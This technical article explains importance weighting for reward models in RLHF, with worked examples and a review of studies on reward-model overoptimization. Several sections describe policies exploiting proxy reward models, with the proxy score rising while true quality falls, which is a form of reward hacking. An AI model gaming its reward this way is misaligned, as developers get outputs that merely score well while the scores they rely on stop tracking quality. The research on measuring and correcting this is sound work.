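# Importance-weighted and off-policy-corrected reward model training

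## Why does a reward model become less accurate as the policy trains?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's answers, a second network called the reward model learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that score highly. The language model wrote the compared answers before this last stage. Its answers change as it trains, so the reward model ends up scoring text unlike the answers people compared. One remedy is importance weighting, which keeps the old comparisons but weights each one by how likely the current language model is to write the two answers.

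Developers now combine RLHF with other training stages, such as reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), still gives RLHF the main role in preference fine-tuning, the stage that shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

The process starts with a model that has learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on prompts with good responses until it follows instructions reasonably well. The fine-tuned model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and a model viewed this way is called a policy. It is usually also the source policy, the one whose responses the labellers compare. It writes two responses to each prompt, and a labeller marks the better one. The prompt, the responses and the mark form a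 preference pair. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

The reward model is typically a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. To connect these numbers with human choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then

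P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Scores of 2 and 1 give A a probability of about 0.73, and so do scores of 102 and 101, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

loss = −log P(preferred response beats rejected response).

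In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over the dataset. The standard method weights every pair equally in this average.

In the last stage the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. The usual algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Developers rarely let it maximize the score alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the fine-tuned one:

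objective = average score − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) over responses sampled from the policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At 10 nats, the policy's responses are, in the geometric mean, about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference.

Liu and colleagues derive the exact solution to this objective. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(score/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With λ = 0.5, one extra point of score multiplies a response's odds by e², or about 7.4. This happens whether the response deserved the point or the reward model awarded it by mistake, so training moves probability towards overrated responses as well as good ones. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization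 for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this "decision-dependent" misspecification, meaning that the optimization itself determines where the reward model has to extrapolate.

### The gold reward model experiment

Practitioners had seen the consequences before anyone measured them carefully, because measuring them with human labellers would have been too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the better one, and then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar, Kirk and colleagues,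 2023) explains that the proxies are smaller because real human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture, and a small proxy is similarly unable to capture a large gold model.

Gao and colleagues then optimized against each proxy using PPO, mostly with the KL penalty set to zero, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a KL divergence from that policy of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000. With both methods, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell, a pattern called overoptimization.

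They described it with short formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and the initial policy, and let the gold score R start at zero. Then

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly the improvement decays. The first formula peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gold score returns to its starting value at d = exp(α/β), which is always e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000.

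"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives a two-part explanation. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, choosing responses with a high proxy score partly selects for lucky noise. Only half of the apparent gain is real if the noise varies as much as the gold score does, but the gold score never falls in this simple case. The paper attributes the fall in gold score mainly to a second effect, which is that the policy's responses leave the range on which the proxy was trained, and the relation between proxy and gold weakens there. For example, if longer answers were always better among the labelled responses, the proxy will score length highly even for answers far longer than any labeller saw, where extra length no longer helps. The paper associates the noise mostly with α and the shift mostly with β. This is an interpretation of the fitted curves. The experiments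 varied the size of the proxy, the amount of data and the size of the policy, but did not compare proxies trained on different kinds of response.

Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β. More comparisons helped once there were more than about 2,000. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but four passes over the same data were no better than one. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

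Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty limited how far the policy moved from the reference policy but didn't change the gold score at any given distance, so it acted much like early stopping. This is not settled, because Lambert writes that a stronger penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given distance, and Gao and colleagues warned that their finding could be sensitive to hyperparameters. If they are right, staying close to the reference only avoids the region where the reward model is wrong, and moving further safely requires a reward model that is more accurate there.

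### What later work confirmed and revised

Later work supports the rise and fall in gold reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. They used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold measure. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well as the formula. The evidence for the general shape is therefore stronger than the evidence for the formula's logarithmic term.

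Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Under this law, optimizing beyond K ≈ log M brings no benefit and risks harm. They tested how the gain depends on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed √log M closely, with R² between 0.947 and 0.992. Plain log M fitted almost as well in several settings, while M and √M fitted clearly worse. √log M grows by only 40 per cent over the tested range, a 500-fold increase in comparisons.

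Aouad and colleagues' theoretical ceiling holds for any method of fitting the proxy, so no weighting scheme could exceed it within their theoretical model. But that model treats the quality of each response as an independent random draw, so a comparison carries no information about responses outside it. Real reward models do generalize from one response to another, and reweighting is an attempt to steer that generalization. Aouad and colleagues also optimized with best-of-n sampling and a related method that reweights sampled responses, leaving policy training and human labels to future work.

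An earlier check at Anthropic, which Lambert recounts, used human comparisons. The researchers split the dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against only one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, the policy's gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. The check probably understates the problem, because two models trained on the same kind of responses will share many of their errors on unfamiliar responses.

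Held-out comparisons usually come from the same source policy as the reward model's training data, so a good result on them is weak assurance about responses that policy would rarely write. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimization equally well. However, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reason in text before judging consistently beat answer-only ones on validation tasks, but that this advantage shrank during policy training and often reversed.

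### Covariate shift and importance weights

Statisticians call this situation covariate shift, in which the inputs follow one distribution in training and another in use, while the rule that assigns labels to inputs stays the same. For a reward model, the input is a prompt with two responses, and the label is the preferred response. Policy training changes which responses appear, but the analysis assumes that the labellers' preferences stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the difference in prediction quality between the two response distributions the reward-model generalization gap.

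Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* classifies overoptimization as a measurement problem, not a generalization problem. The two descriptions are compatible. The policy does generalize, since its proxy score also rises on new prompts. The reward model fails to generalize, because its scores measured quality fairly well on the source policy's responses but measure it less well on the current policy's.

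The standard correction for covariate shift goes back to Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Write p₀ for the source distribution, which produced the data, and p₁ for the target distribution, on which the model should be accurate. For any loss ℓ,

E₁[ℓ(z)] = E₀[w(z) ℓ(z)], with w(z) = p₁(z) / p₀(z),

where E₁ and E₀ are averages under the target and the source. The identity follows from multiplying and dividing by p₀ inside the average. It requires that p₀ be above zero wherever p₁ is. The ratio w is the importance weight. Under covariate shift the probability of the label given the input is the same above and below the line and cancels, so the weight depends on the inputs alone and nobody needs to know the labelling rule to compute it.

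In an example with invented numbers, 80 per cent of the labelled responses are short and 20 per cent are long, and policy training has reversed these shares. The reward model's average loss is 0.3 on short responses and 0.9 on long ones, which is worse than the 0.69 of a coin flip. Its average loss on the labelled data is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42, which looks acceptable, but on the current policy's responses it is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each response by the ratio of its type's new share to its old share, which is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for short responses and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for long ones. The weighted average over the old data is then 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.9 = 0.78, which matches the loss on the new distribution and requires no new labels. Training on the weighted loss penalises errors on long responses more heavily. Preference data contain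 two responses per example, so the weight for a pair is the product of two such ratios.

### Reweighting or relabelling

The more common response to the shift is to collect new comparisons. In iterated RLHF, developers sample responses from the latest policy, have people label them, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, and the constants stay the same, the final gold score is βd log k higher than with a single round. Under the formula, the extra rounds do not reduce the loss from noise.

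*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four such rounds with a gold model of 7 billion parameters as the labeller, a policy of 410 million and proxies of 70 million in the main runs. After one round, the gold score turned negative once divergence passed about 200 nats. Later rounds kept it positive even at high divergence, although the gains flattened after the third and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Training on the comparisons from all rounds together worked best, partly because the dataset was larger. Training each new reward model only on the latest round's comparisons, which changed the data's origin but not its amount, also avoided the collapse. The models were small and the labels simulated, but the result suggests that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number.

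In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give the expense and time of collecting new labels as their reason for reweighting the existing comparisons, which requires no new responses or judgements. However, reweighting can only shift emphasis among responses that labellers have already seen, while new comparisons add information about responses that the source policy seldom or never generated. Reweighting therefore doesn't help if none of the existing responses resembles what the policy now produces.

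Ackermann and colleagues call their correction "off-policy", but in reinforcement learning that term usually concerns the policy gradient, the estimate of how to change the policy's parameters to raise expected reward. PPO, for instance, may take several update steps on one batch of responses, and it uses the ratio between the updated policy's probabilities and those of the slightly older policy that wrote the batch. This ratio corrects for the age of the responses but not for errors in their rewards. Off-policy reward modelling uses a ratio in the reward model's loss, and it compares the current policy with the source policy, which may be a whole training run older.

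## How are old comparisons reweighted towards the current policy?

The weight for an old comparison follows from how the comparison came about. A prompt x came up with probability d(x). The source policy, written π₀, produced two responses y₁ and y₂ independently of each other. A labeller then made a choice c between them, with probability P(c | x, y₁, y₂). The probability of the whole record is the product of these terms:

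p₀ = d(x) · π₀(y₁ | x) · π₀(y₂ | x) · P(c | x, y₁, y₂).

If the current policy π had written the responses instead, for the same prompts and the same labellers, the probability of the same record would be

p₁ = d(x) · π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x) · P(c | x, y₁, y₂).

Dividing the second line by the first gives the importance weight. The prompt term and the label term appear in both lines and cancel, which leaves

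w = [π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] · [π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)].

This product of two response ratios is the pair weight. Ackermann and colleagues write it with the preferred and rejected responses instead of the first and second, which is equivalent because the order of the factors doesn't change the product. The label term cancels even if labellers are noisy, as long as the same responses would be judged the same way in both settings.

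Training then minimizes the weighted version of the usual loss over the N old comparisons:

(1/N) · Σ w · [−log P(preferred response beats rejected response)].

A weight of 5 multiplies a comparison's gradient by five. The gradient is also scaled by 1 − q, where q is the probability that the reward model already gives to the labeller's choice. A comparison with weight 5 and q = 0.99 therefore has a combined factor of 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, which is smaller than the 1/3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.17 for a comparison with weight 1/3 and q = 0.5.

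Every comparison in the dataset has a finite weight because, as Ackermann and colleagues point out, a language model's output layer gives every possible response a probability above zero. The weights are specific to one version of the policy, so strictly the reward model would have to be retrained with new weights after every policy update. That would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues recompute the weights only after a long block of updates.

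### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The source policy generates them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the current policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The importance weights of the individual responses are 1/3, 1 and 5.

| Pair | Frequency under the source | Pair weight | Frequency after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.36 | 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 | 0.12 |
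| A and C | 2 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.12 | 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 | 0.20 |
| B and C | 2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.30 |

The factor of 2 accounts for either response coming first. The last column matches what two draws from the current policy would give, for instance 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30 for B and C. The remaining draws give the same response twice, and the reward model learns nothing from them because a response always ties with itself. Among pairs of different responses, the share comparing A and B falls from two thirds to about a fifth, while the share comparing B and C rises from a ninth to nearly half.

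The same weights can correct a measurement of the reward model's accuracy. Suppose labellers rank B above C above A, but the reward model ranks C above B above A, so it gets only the pair of B and C wrong. The same reward model then has an accuracy of 0.48/0.54, or 89 per cent, on informative pairs from the source policy and 0.32/0.62, or 52 per cent, on those from the current policy. Weighting the old held-out comparisons gives 52 per cent.

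*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy with respect to a stated distribution over pairs of responses, and warns that benchmark figures may mislead because accuracy depends on that distribution.

The weights average exactly one over all pairs that the source policy could write for a prompt, including identical pairs. Exact weights therefore shift emphasis between responses to a prompt but, on average, don't change the prompt's share of the loss. A real dataset often has just one comparison per prompt, so the prompt's share depends on which pair was sampled. In the example, the prompt counts fifteen times as much if its one comparison is B against C rather than A against B.

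The current policy's probabilities must be divided by the source policy's, because the source policy determines how often each pair occurs in the data. Without this division, A and B would remain the most common informative pair, with 51 per cent of the total instead of the correct 19. Ackermann and colleagues show that leaving it out is correct only if the source policy gives all responses the same probability.

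### Weighting only one of the two responses

Both responses in a pair come from the old policy, so a weight on one of them corrects only half of the shift. If the weight always goes to the first response, regardless of the label, the weighted data look like comparisons between one response from the current policy and one from the old policy. In the example, the pair B and C would have a frequency of 0.18 instead of 0.30, and A and C would become the most common pair at 0.32. The reward model would learn mainly to tell new responses from old ones, although late in policy training it mostly needs to tell new responses from each other.

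Weighting by the preferred response alone does more damage, because the weight then depends on the label. Suppose labellers are evenly split between A and C, and a comparison gets weight 5 when they choose C and 1/3 when they choose A. C would then win 5/(5 + 1/3), or 94 per cent, of the weighted comparisons. The pair weight is 5/3 whichever response they choose, so the split stays even.

The size of the distortion has a simple form. Let p be the true probability that labellers prefer response a to response b, and write w(a) and w(b) for the importance weights of the single responses. A reward model flexible enough to fit the weighted data will learn

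r(a) − r(b) = log[p/(1 − p)] + log w(a) − log w(b).

The first term is the correct Bradley–Terry difference. The other two add a bonus of log(π/π₀) to every response, which raises the scores of responses that the policy already writes more often than the source policy did. If the source policy is also the reference in the KL penalty, the penalty subtracts λ log(π/π₀), which only partly cancels the bonus when λ is below one. Weighting only the rejected response reverses the sign of the bonus, so these responses score lower instead. One-sided weights raise further questions in direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

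### Changed prompts and dependent pairs

The pair weight assumes that the prompts are the same in both settings and that the two responses are independent draws from one known model. Either assumption can fail even if the labellers' preferences don't change.

If users or developers now bring different prompts, the prompt terms no longer cancel. With d₀ for the labelled prompts and d₁ for the prompts in use, the weight becomes

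w = [d₁(x) / d₀(x)] · [π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] · [π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)].

Each comparison's weight includes the prompt ratio only once, because both responses answer the same prompt. Suppose 80 per cent of the labelled prompts ask for summaries and 20 per cent for code, but the two are equally common in use. The ratios are then 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for summaries and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for code. If the three-response prompt asks for code, its comparison of B with C gets a weight of 2.5 × 5 = 12.5. Without the prompt ratio, the reward model would still fit the current policy's responses, but mostly its summaries. In practice, the prompt ratio is harder to obtain than the response probabilities, which the policy provides. Usually no model supplies d₀ or d₁, so their ratio has to be estimated.

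The method of pairing responses can also differ, even when the prompts and policies are the same. In general, the weight is the pair's probability in the target setting divided by its probability under the procedure that produced it. The denominator reduces to π₀(y₁ | x) · π₀(y₂ | x) only if that procedure drew both responses independently from a single model π₀.

Public datasets often break this condition. As Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, describe, each comparison in the Chatbot Arena data sets one model against another, and the UltraFeedback dataset collects responses to each prompt from several models. If model m₁ wrote y₁ and model m₂ wrote y₂, the correct weight is

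w = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x) / [m₁(y₁ | x) · m₂(y₂ | x)].

If m₂ is the current policy, its ratio is one, so only the other response needs a weight. One-sided weighting is therefore correct when an old response is compared with a new one, but not when both responses are old.

A single dataset may need several of these formulas. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) creates what it calls a mixture response shift by adding two responses from Mistral-7B-Instruct to the two already in the dataset for each prompt. Of the six possible pairs, one has two old responses, one has two new responses, and four have one of each. Weighting any pair with an old response requires the probability that the response's source policy gave it. Ackermann and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which needs the source policy's probability for every response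 in the training data.

Selection also changes the frequencies. In the later rounds of an iterated form of DPO, Lin and colleagues draw eight responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. These pairs have wide gaps in quality far more often than pairs drawn at random. The table shows this selection in the three-response example, pairing the best and worst of three source responses under a reward model that ranks C above B above A. It also includes pairs with one response from each policy.

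| Pair | Target frequency | One response from each policy: frequency | Weight needed | Best and worst of three: frequency | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.486 | 0.25 |
| A and C | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.234 | 0.85 |
| B and C | 0.30 | 0.18 | 1.67 | 0.036 | 8.33 |

When each pair contains one response from each policy, the weights in the table are averages over which policy wrote which response. Applying the ordinary pair weights of 1/3, 5/3 and 5 to the selected pairs would give frequencies of 0.16, 0.39 and 0.18. The comparison of the top-ranked response with the bottom-ranked one would dominate, and the close comparison of B with C would get too little weight.

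For real text, where two samples are almost never identical, the correct weight is the ordinary pair weight divided by [n(n − 1)/2] · Gⁿ⁻². Here n is the number of responses drawn, and G is the probability that one more response from the source policy would score between the two that were kept. For n = 8, the divisor is 28G⁶, which is about 15 for a pair with G = 0.9 and about 0.002 for a pair with G = 0.2. If the two pairs have equal ordinary weights, the pair with G = 0.2 should count about 8,300 times as much as the other. A correction this large is hardly usable, so it is better to avoid the problem by keeping some randomly chosen pairs when collecting the data.

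### Measuring prompt shift and response shift separately

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to test whether prompts or responses matter more. They took a public reward model for English text and a set of human comparisons between summaries. They machine-translated the prompts, the responses, or both into French, Spanish and German, one language at a time, and averaged the model's accuracy over the three languages.

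| | English responses | Translated responses |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 72.3% | 65.7% |
| Translated prompts | 70.3% | 64.4% |

Translating the responses cost 6.6 percentage points and translating the prompts cost 2.0. The two effects nearly add up, since translating both cost 7.9.

In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with a probability they could gradually increase. Accuracy again depended more on the responses than on the prompts, and even completely random prompts reduced it less than the researchers expected. This makes the small effect of prompt shift less reassuring, because a reward model that keeps most of its accuracy when the prompt is nonsense is probably largely ignoring the prompt, and so may miss whether the response answers the question.

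LeVine and colleagues also tested calibration, or how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The average gap was 14.5 percentage points on the original data, 10.8 with translated prompts and 20.0 with translated responses. As random changes to the responses grew, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, and confidence dropped to match it only when the text was far from normal. A policy starts training close to the source policy, so its early responses fall in the range where the reward model is overconfident.

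In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on 26 reward models. They made five kinds of change to prompts, such as adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link at the end, and five kinds to responses, such as using synonyms, adding length or translating the text. They then measured how much each change lowered the probability that the reward model gave to the preferred response. On chat data, response changes caused a statistically significant drop in 66 of the 130 combinations of model and change, and prompt changes did so in 41 of 130. Translation significantly lowered the probability in 22 models and synonyms in 20, while the most harmful prompt change, the web link, did so in 13.

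These totals support LeVine and colleagues' ranking, but with reservations. Longer responses lowered confidence significantly in only 4 models, fewer than the web link did. The prompt changes were also deliberately superficial, whereas a translation replaces nearly every word, so the test didn't compare shifts of equal size. A drop in confidence also doesn't necessarily reverse a ranking.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 75.2 per cent on ordinary test comparisons and 66.5 per cent when GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated the responses but not the prompts. It was 62.1 per cent on mathematics and code, but there both the prompts and the responses had changed.

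A smaller experiment by Razin and colleagues separated the effect of new prompts from that of new responses. The prompts were questions about whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred responses always expressed agreement. Ordinary reward models made no errors on new prompts, on paraphrased responses, or on both together. The researchers also tested implicit reward models, which derive the score from a language model's own probabilities, as DPO does. These were just as accurate on new prompts with the original responses, but when the responses were paraphrased, their accuracy fell to about 2 per cent, so they almost always scored the wrong response higher. The harm from a shift in responses therefore depends partly on how the reward model computes its score.

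Paraphrase and translation are convenient tests because the correct label should stay the same, but they imitate policy training poorly. Unlike policy training, they don't favour text that the reward model overrates, so these tests may understate the harm. They also give little evidence about whether weights would help. An English-speaking source policy would almost never have written the French responses, so no weighting of its comparisons could add them.

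Lin and colleagues tested more realistic shifts. To test response shift, they kept the UltraFeedback test prompts and generated new responses with two versions of Llama 3 8B, one instruction-tuned and the other also trained with iterated DPO. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs under the dataset's original protocol. To test prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with the same labellers judging both. Ordinary reward models outperformed DPO's implicit reward models under both kinds of shift.

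Tests across whole datasets are more common, but they can't attribute a drop in score to one level. In another of Lin and colleagues' experiments, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, scored 78 per cent on that dataset's test set, 74 per cent on Chatbot Arena and 58 per cent on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that people had judged. The datasets differed in their prompts, the models that wrote the responses, how the pairs were formed and who labelled them. Part of the drop may therefore come from real disagreement between the human labellers and GPT-4, which labelled UltraFeedback. Importance weights can't correct for that disagreement.

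Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, show that such transfer can be erratic, even with a training method meant to improve it. They trained a larger reward model on labels from a smaller one, using a single helpfulness dataset. The larger model was 0.3 points more accurate than the smaller one on that dataset, 4.7 points more accurate on a second and 2.6 points less accurate on a third.

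*Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that comparisons of responses from the base model that would later be trained led to a better final policy than comparisons of responses from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both experiments used the same prompts and the same labeller, GPT-4.1. The final policy's win rate was 26.8 per cent with the base model's responses and 22.4 per cent with Gemini's. Its score on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, was also higher with the base model's responses, at 0.304 against 0.280.

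Combining both sets raised the win rate to 30.7 per cent but left the HealthBench score at 0.303. *Chasing the Tail* suggests that the reward model learned superficial features from the Gemini responses, which an automatic judge scores highly. GPT-4.1 both labelled the data and judged the final policies. The win rate may also have risen because the combined set had more comparisons.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage for language models that reason in text before judging several responses against each other. Judges trained on the policy's own responses led to better policies than judges trained on another model's responses, and also did better than a larger model that had received only instructions. Both papers used newly generated responses that matched the policy, so their results show the benefit of training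 on matching responses, which is at most what reweighting old ones could recover.

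## When does reweighting change what a reward model learns?

Reweighting changes the loss that a reward model is trained to minimize, but the same model can minimize both the weighted and unweighted losses. With unlimited data, importance weights change the fitted model only if it is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true preferences everywhere (Shimodaira, 2000).

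The reason is easiest to see for a single pair. Suppose labellers choose response A over response B with probability p, and the reward model predicts probability q. The expected loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = p. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, shows that the excess over this minimum is the KL divergence between the true and the predicted label probabilities, which is never negative. A reward model that predicts every pair correctly therefore has the lowest possible loss on each pair, and so on any weighted average of them. A misspecified model has to accept errors on some pairs to avoid errors on others, and the weights determine which errors it accepts.

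### An example with answer length

Suppose labellers care only about length, and the true reward of an answer with L tokens is −(L − 50)²/100, so 50 tokens is ideal. The source policy writes 20 or 40 tokens with probability 0.45 each, and 60 or 80 tokens with probability 0.05 each. Policy training has swapped these probabilities, so the current policy mostly writes 60 or 80 tokens.

| Lengths compared | Labellers choose the longer answer | Frequency under the source | Pair weight | Frequency under the policy |
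|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 40 | 99.97% | 0.405 | 1/81 | 0.005 |
| 60 and 80 | 0.03% | 0.005 | 81 | 0.405 |
| 20 and 60 | 99.97% | 0.045 | 1 | 0.045 |
| 40 and 80 | 0.03% | 0.045 | 1 | 0.045 |
| 20 and 80 | 50% | 0.045 | 1 | 0.045 |
| 40 and 60 | 50% | 0.045 | 1 | 0.045 |

The remaining 41 per cent of pairs are ties between answers of equal length.

A reward model that is linear in length has one parameter, the score per token. With unlimited source comparisons and no weights, the best value is +0.039, because most of the informative comparisons are between 20-token and 40-token answers. This model gives an 80-token answer a 69 per cent chance of beating a 60-token one, although labellers almost never choose the longer one. With the pair weights, the best value is −0.039, and the model correctly scores 60-token answers above 80-token ones. It also wrongly scores 20-token answers above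 40-token ones, but the current policy seldom produces either length.

The weighted model is accurate only near the policy that supplied the weights. If the policy were trained against this model for long enough, the policy's answers would become shorter than the ideal 50 tokens.

Adding an L² term makes the model well specified, because the true reward equals L − L²/100 plus a constant, and the constant cancels in every comparison. With unlimited data, fitting the quadratic model recovers these coefficients with or without weights.

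### The cost of weights that a model does not need

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a stronger result for limited data. For a broad class of well-specified models, ordinary unweighted training on source data achieves the best possible worst-case accuracy on the target, up to a constant factor. No other method can do better, whether or not it uses weights. The excess loss shrinks roughly in proportion to

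Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

where n is the number of source examples. The matrices I_S and I_T are the Fisher information under the source and the target, which measures how precisely an average example pins down the parameters. With a single parameter, the formula is just the ratio I_T/I_S divided by n. The result holds even if the importance weights have no upper limit.

A variant of the length example shows that unnecessary weights can greatly increase variance. Suppose the true reward is 0.04 per token, so the linear model is correct. The gaps between the compared lengths have the same distribution under both policies, so I_T/I_S equals one and the shift does not harm unweighted training. Weighted training also converges to 0.04, but its estimate has about 40 times the variance because it relies mostly on the rare comparisons of 60 with 80 tokens.

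For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues found instead that weighted training is the best possible method in certain worst cases, provided the weights are bounded. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) covers options between unweighted and fully weighted linear regression by raising the weights to a power from 0 to 1. The coefficients converge to the same values for every power if the model is correct, but if it is misspecified, a power below 1 can move those values away from the best fit for the target.

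Weights may also respond to shifts in features that have nothing to do with the label. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that this can add variance without correcting anything, even when the weights are exact. A language model's probabilities depend on every token, so if policy training makes "certainly" more common than "of course" as an opening, the weights change even if labellers are indifferent between the two. Jiao and colleagues propose learning a compact representation that keeps what predicts the label, and computing the weights from that. This method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six datasets, none of which contained preference pairs for language models.

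### Are real reward models misspecified?

Ackermann and colleagues assume that the reward model generally cannot represent the true human reward. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models have so many parameters that they are approximately well specified. If both are partly right, reweighting should help less as reward models grow.

*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) supports this intermediate view with a study of kernel ridge regression, which covers both simple linear models and very flexible ones. As data accumulate, the fitted function approaches the best available approximation to the truth, and which approximation is best depends on the weights. Even a flexible model can be misspecified, for instance if it can represent only smooth functions and the truth has a jump. Greater capacity improves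 the approximation everywhere, so the choice of weights matters less.

More parameters can't remove every kind of misspecification, because a reward model gives each response a single score. Suppose a third of labellers rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If the policy produces all three responses equally often, the best fit gives them equal scores. If it produces B 80 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent each, the best fit ranks them A, B, C. If it mostly produces C, the ranking is B, C, A. The weights therefore affect the result however large the network is. Whether such cycles are common enough to matter depends on how much the labellers disagree.

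### The argument that ordinary RLHF is inconsistent

Statisticians call an estimate inconsistent if it stays wrong however much data it receives. Ackermann and colleagues argue that the reward model in ordinary RLHF is inconsistent in this sense. Their argument uses two ideal parameter settings. One, θ°, has the lowest expected loss on pairs from the source policy. The other, θ*, has the lowest expected loss on pairs from the current policy. As source comparisons accumulate, the loss of the unweighted reward model approaches that of θ°, but policy training needs θ*. If L_π is the expected loss on the current policy's pairs, then

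L_π(θ°) ≥ L_π(θ*),

because θ* is by definition the minimizer. In the first length example, θ° is +0.039 and θ* is −0.039. Their losses on the current policy's pairs are 0.94 and 0.62, including the pairs of equal length.

The error carries over to the policy gradient, which depends on the reward model's scores. According to Ackermann and colleagues, it generally affects the final policy too, so that a policy optimized against θ° scores lower under θ* than one optimized against θ*. More comparisons from the source policy would not remove this difference.

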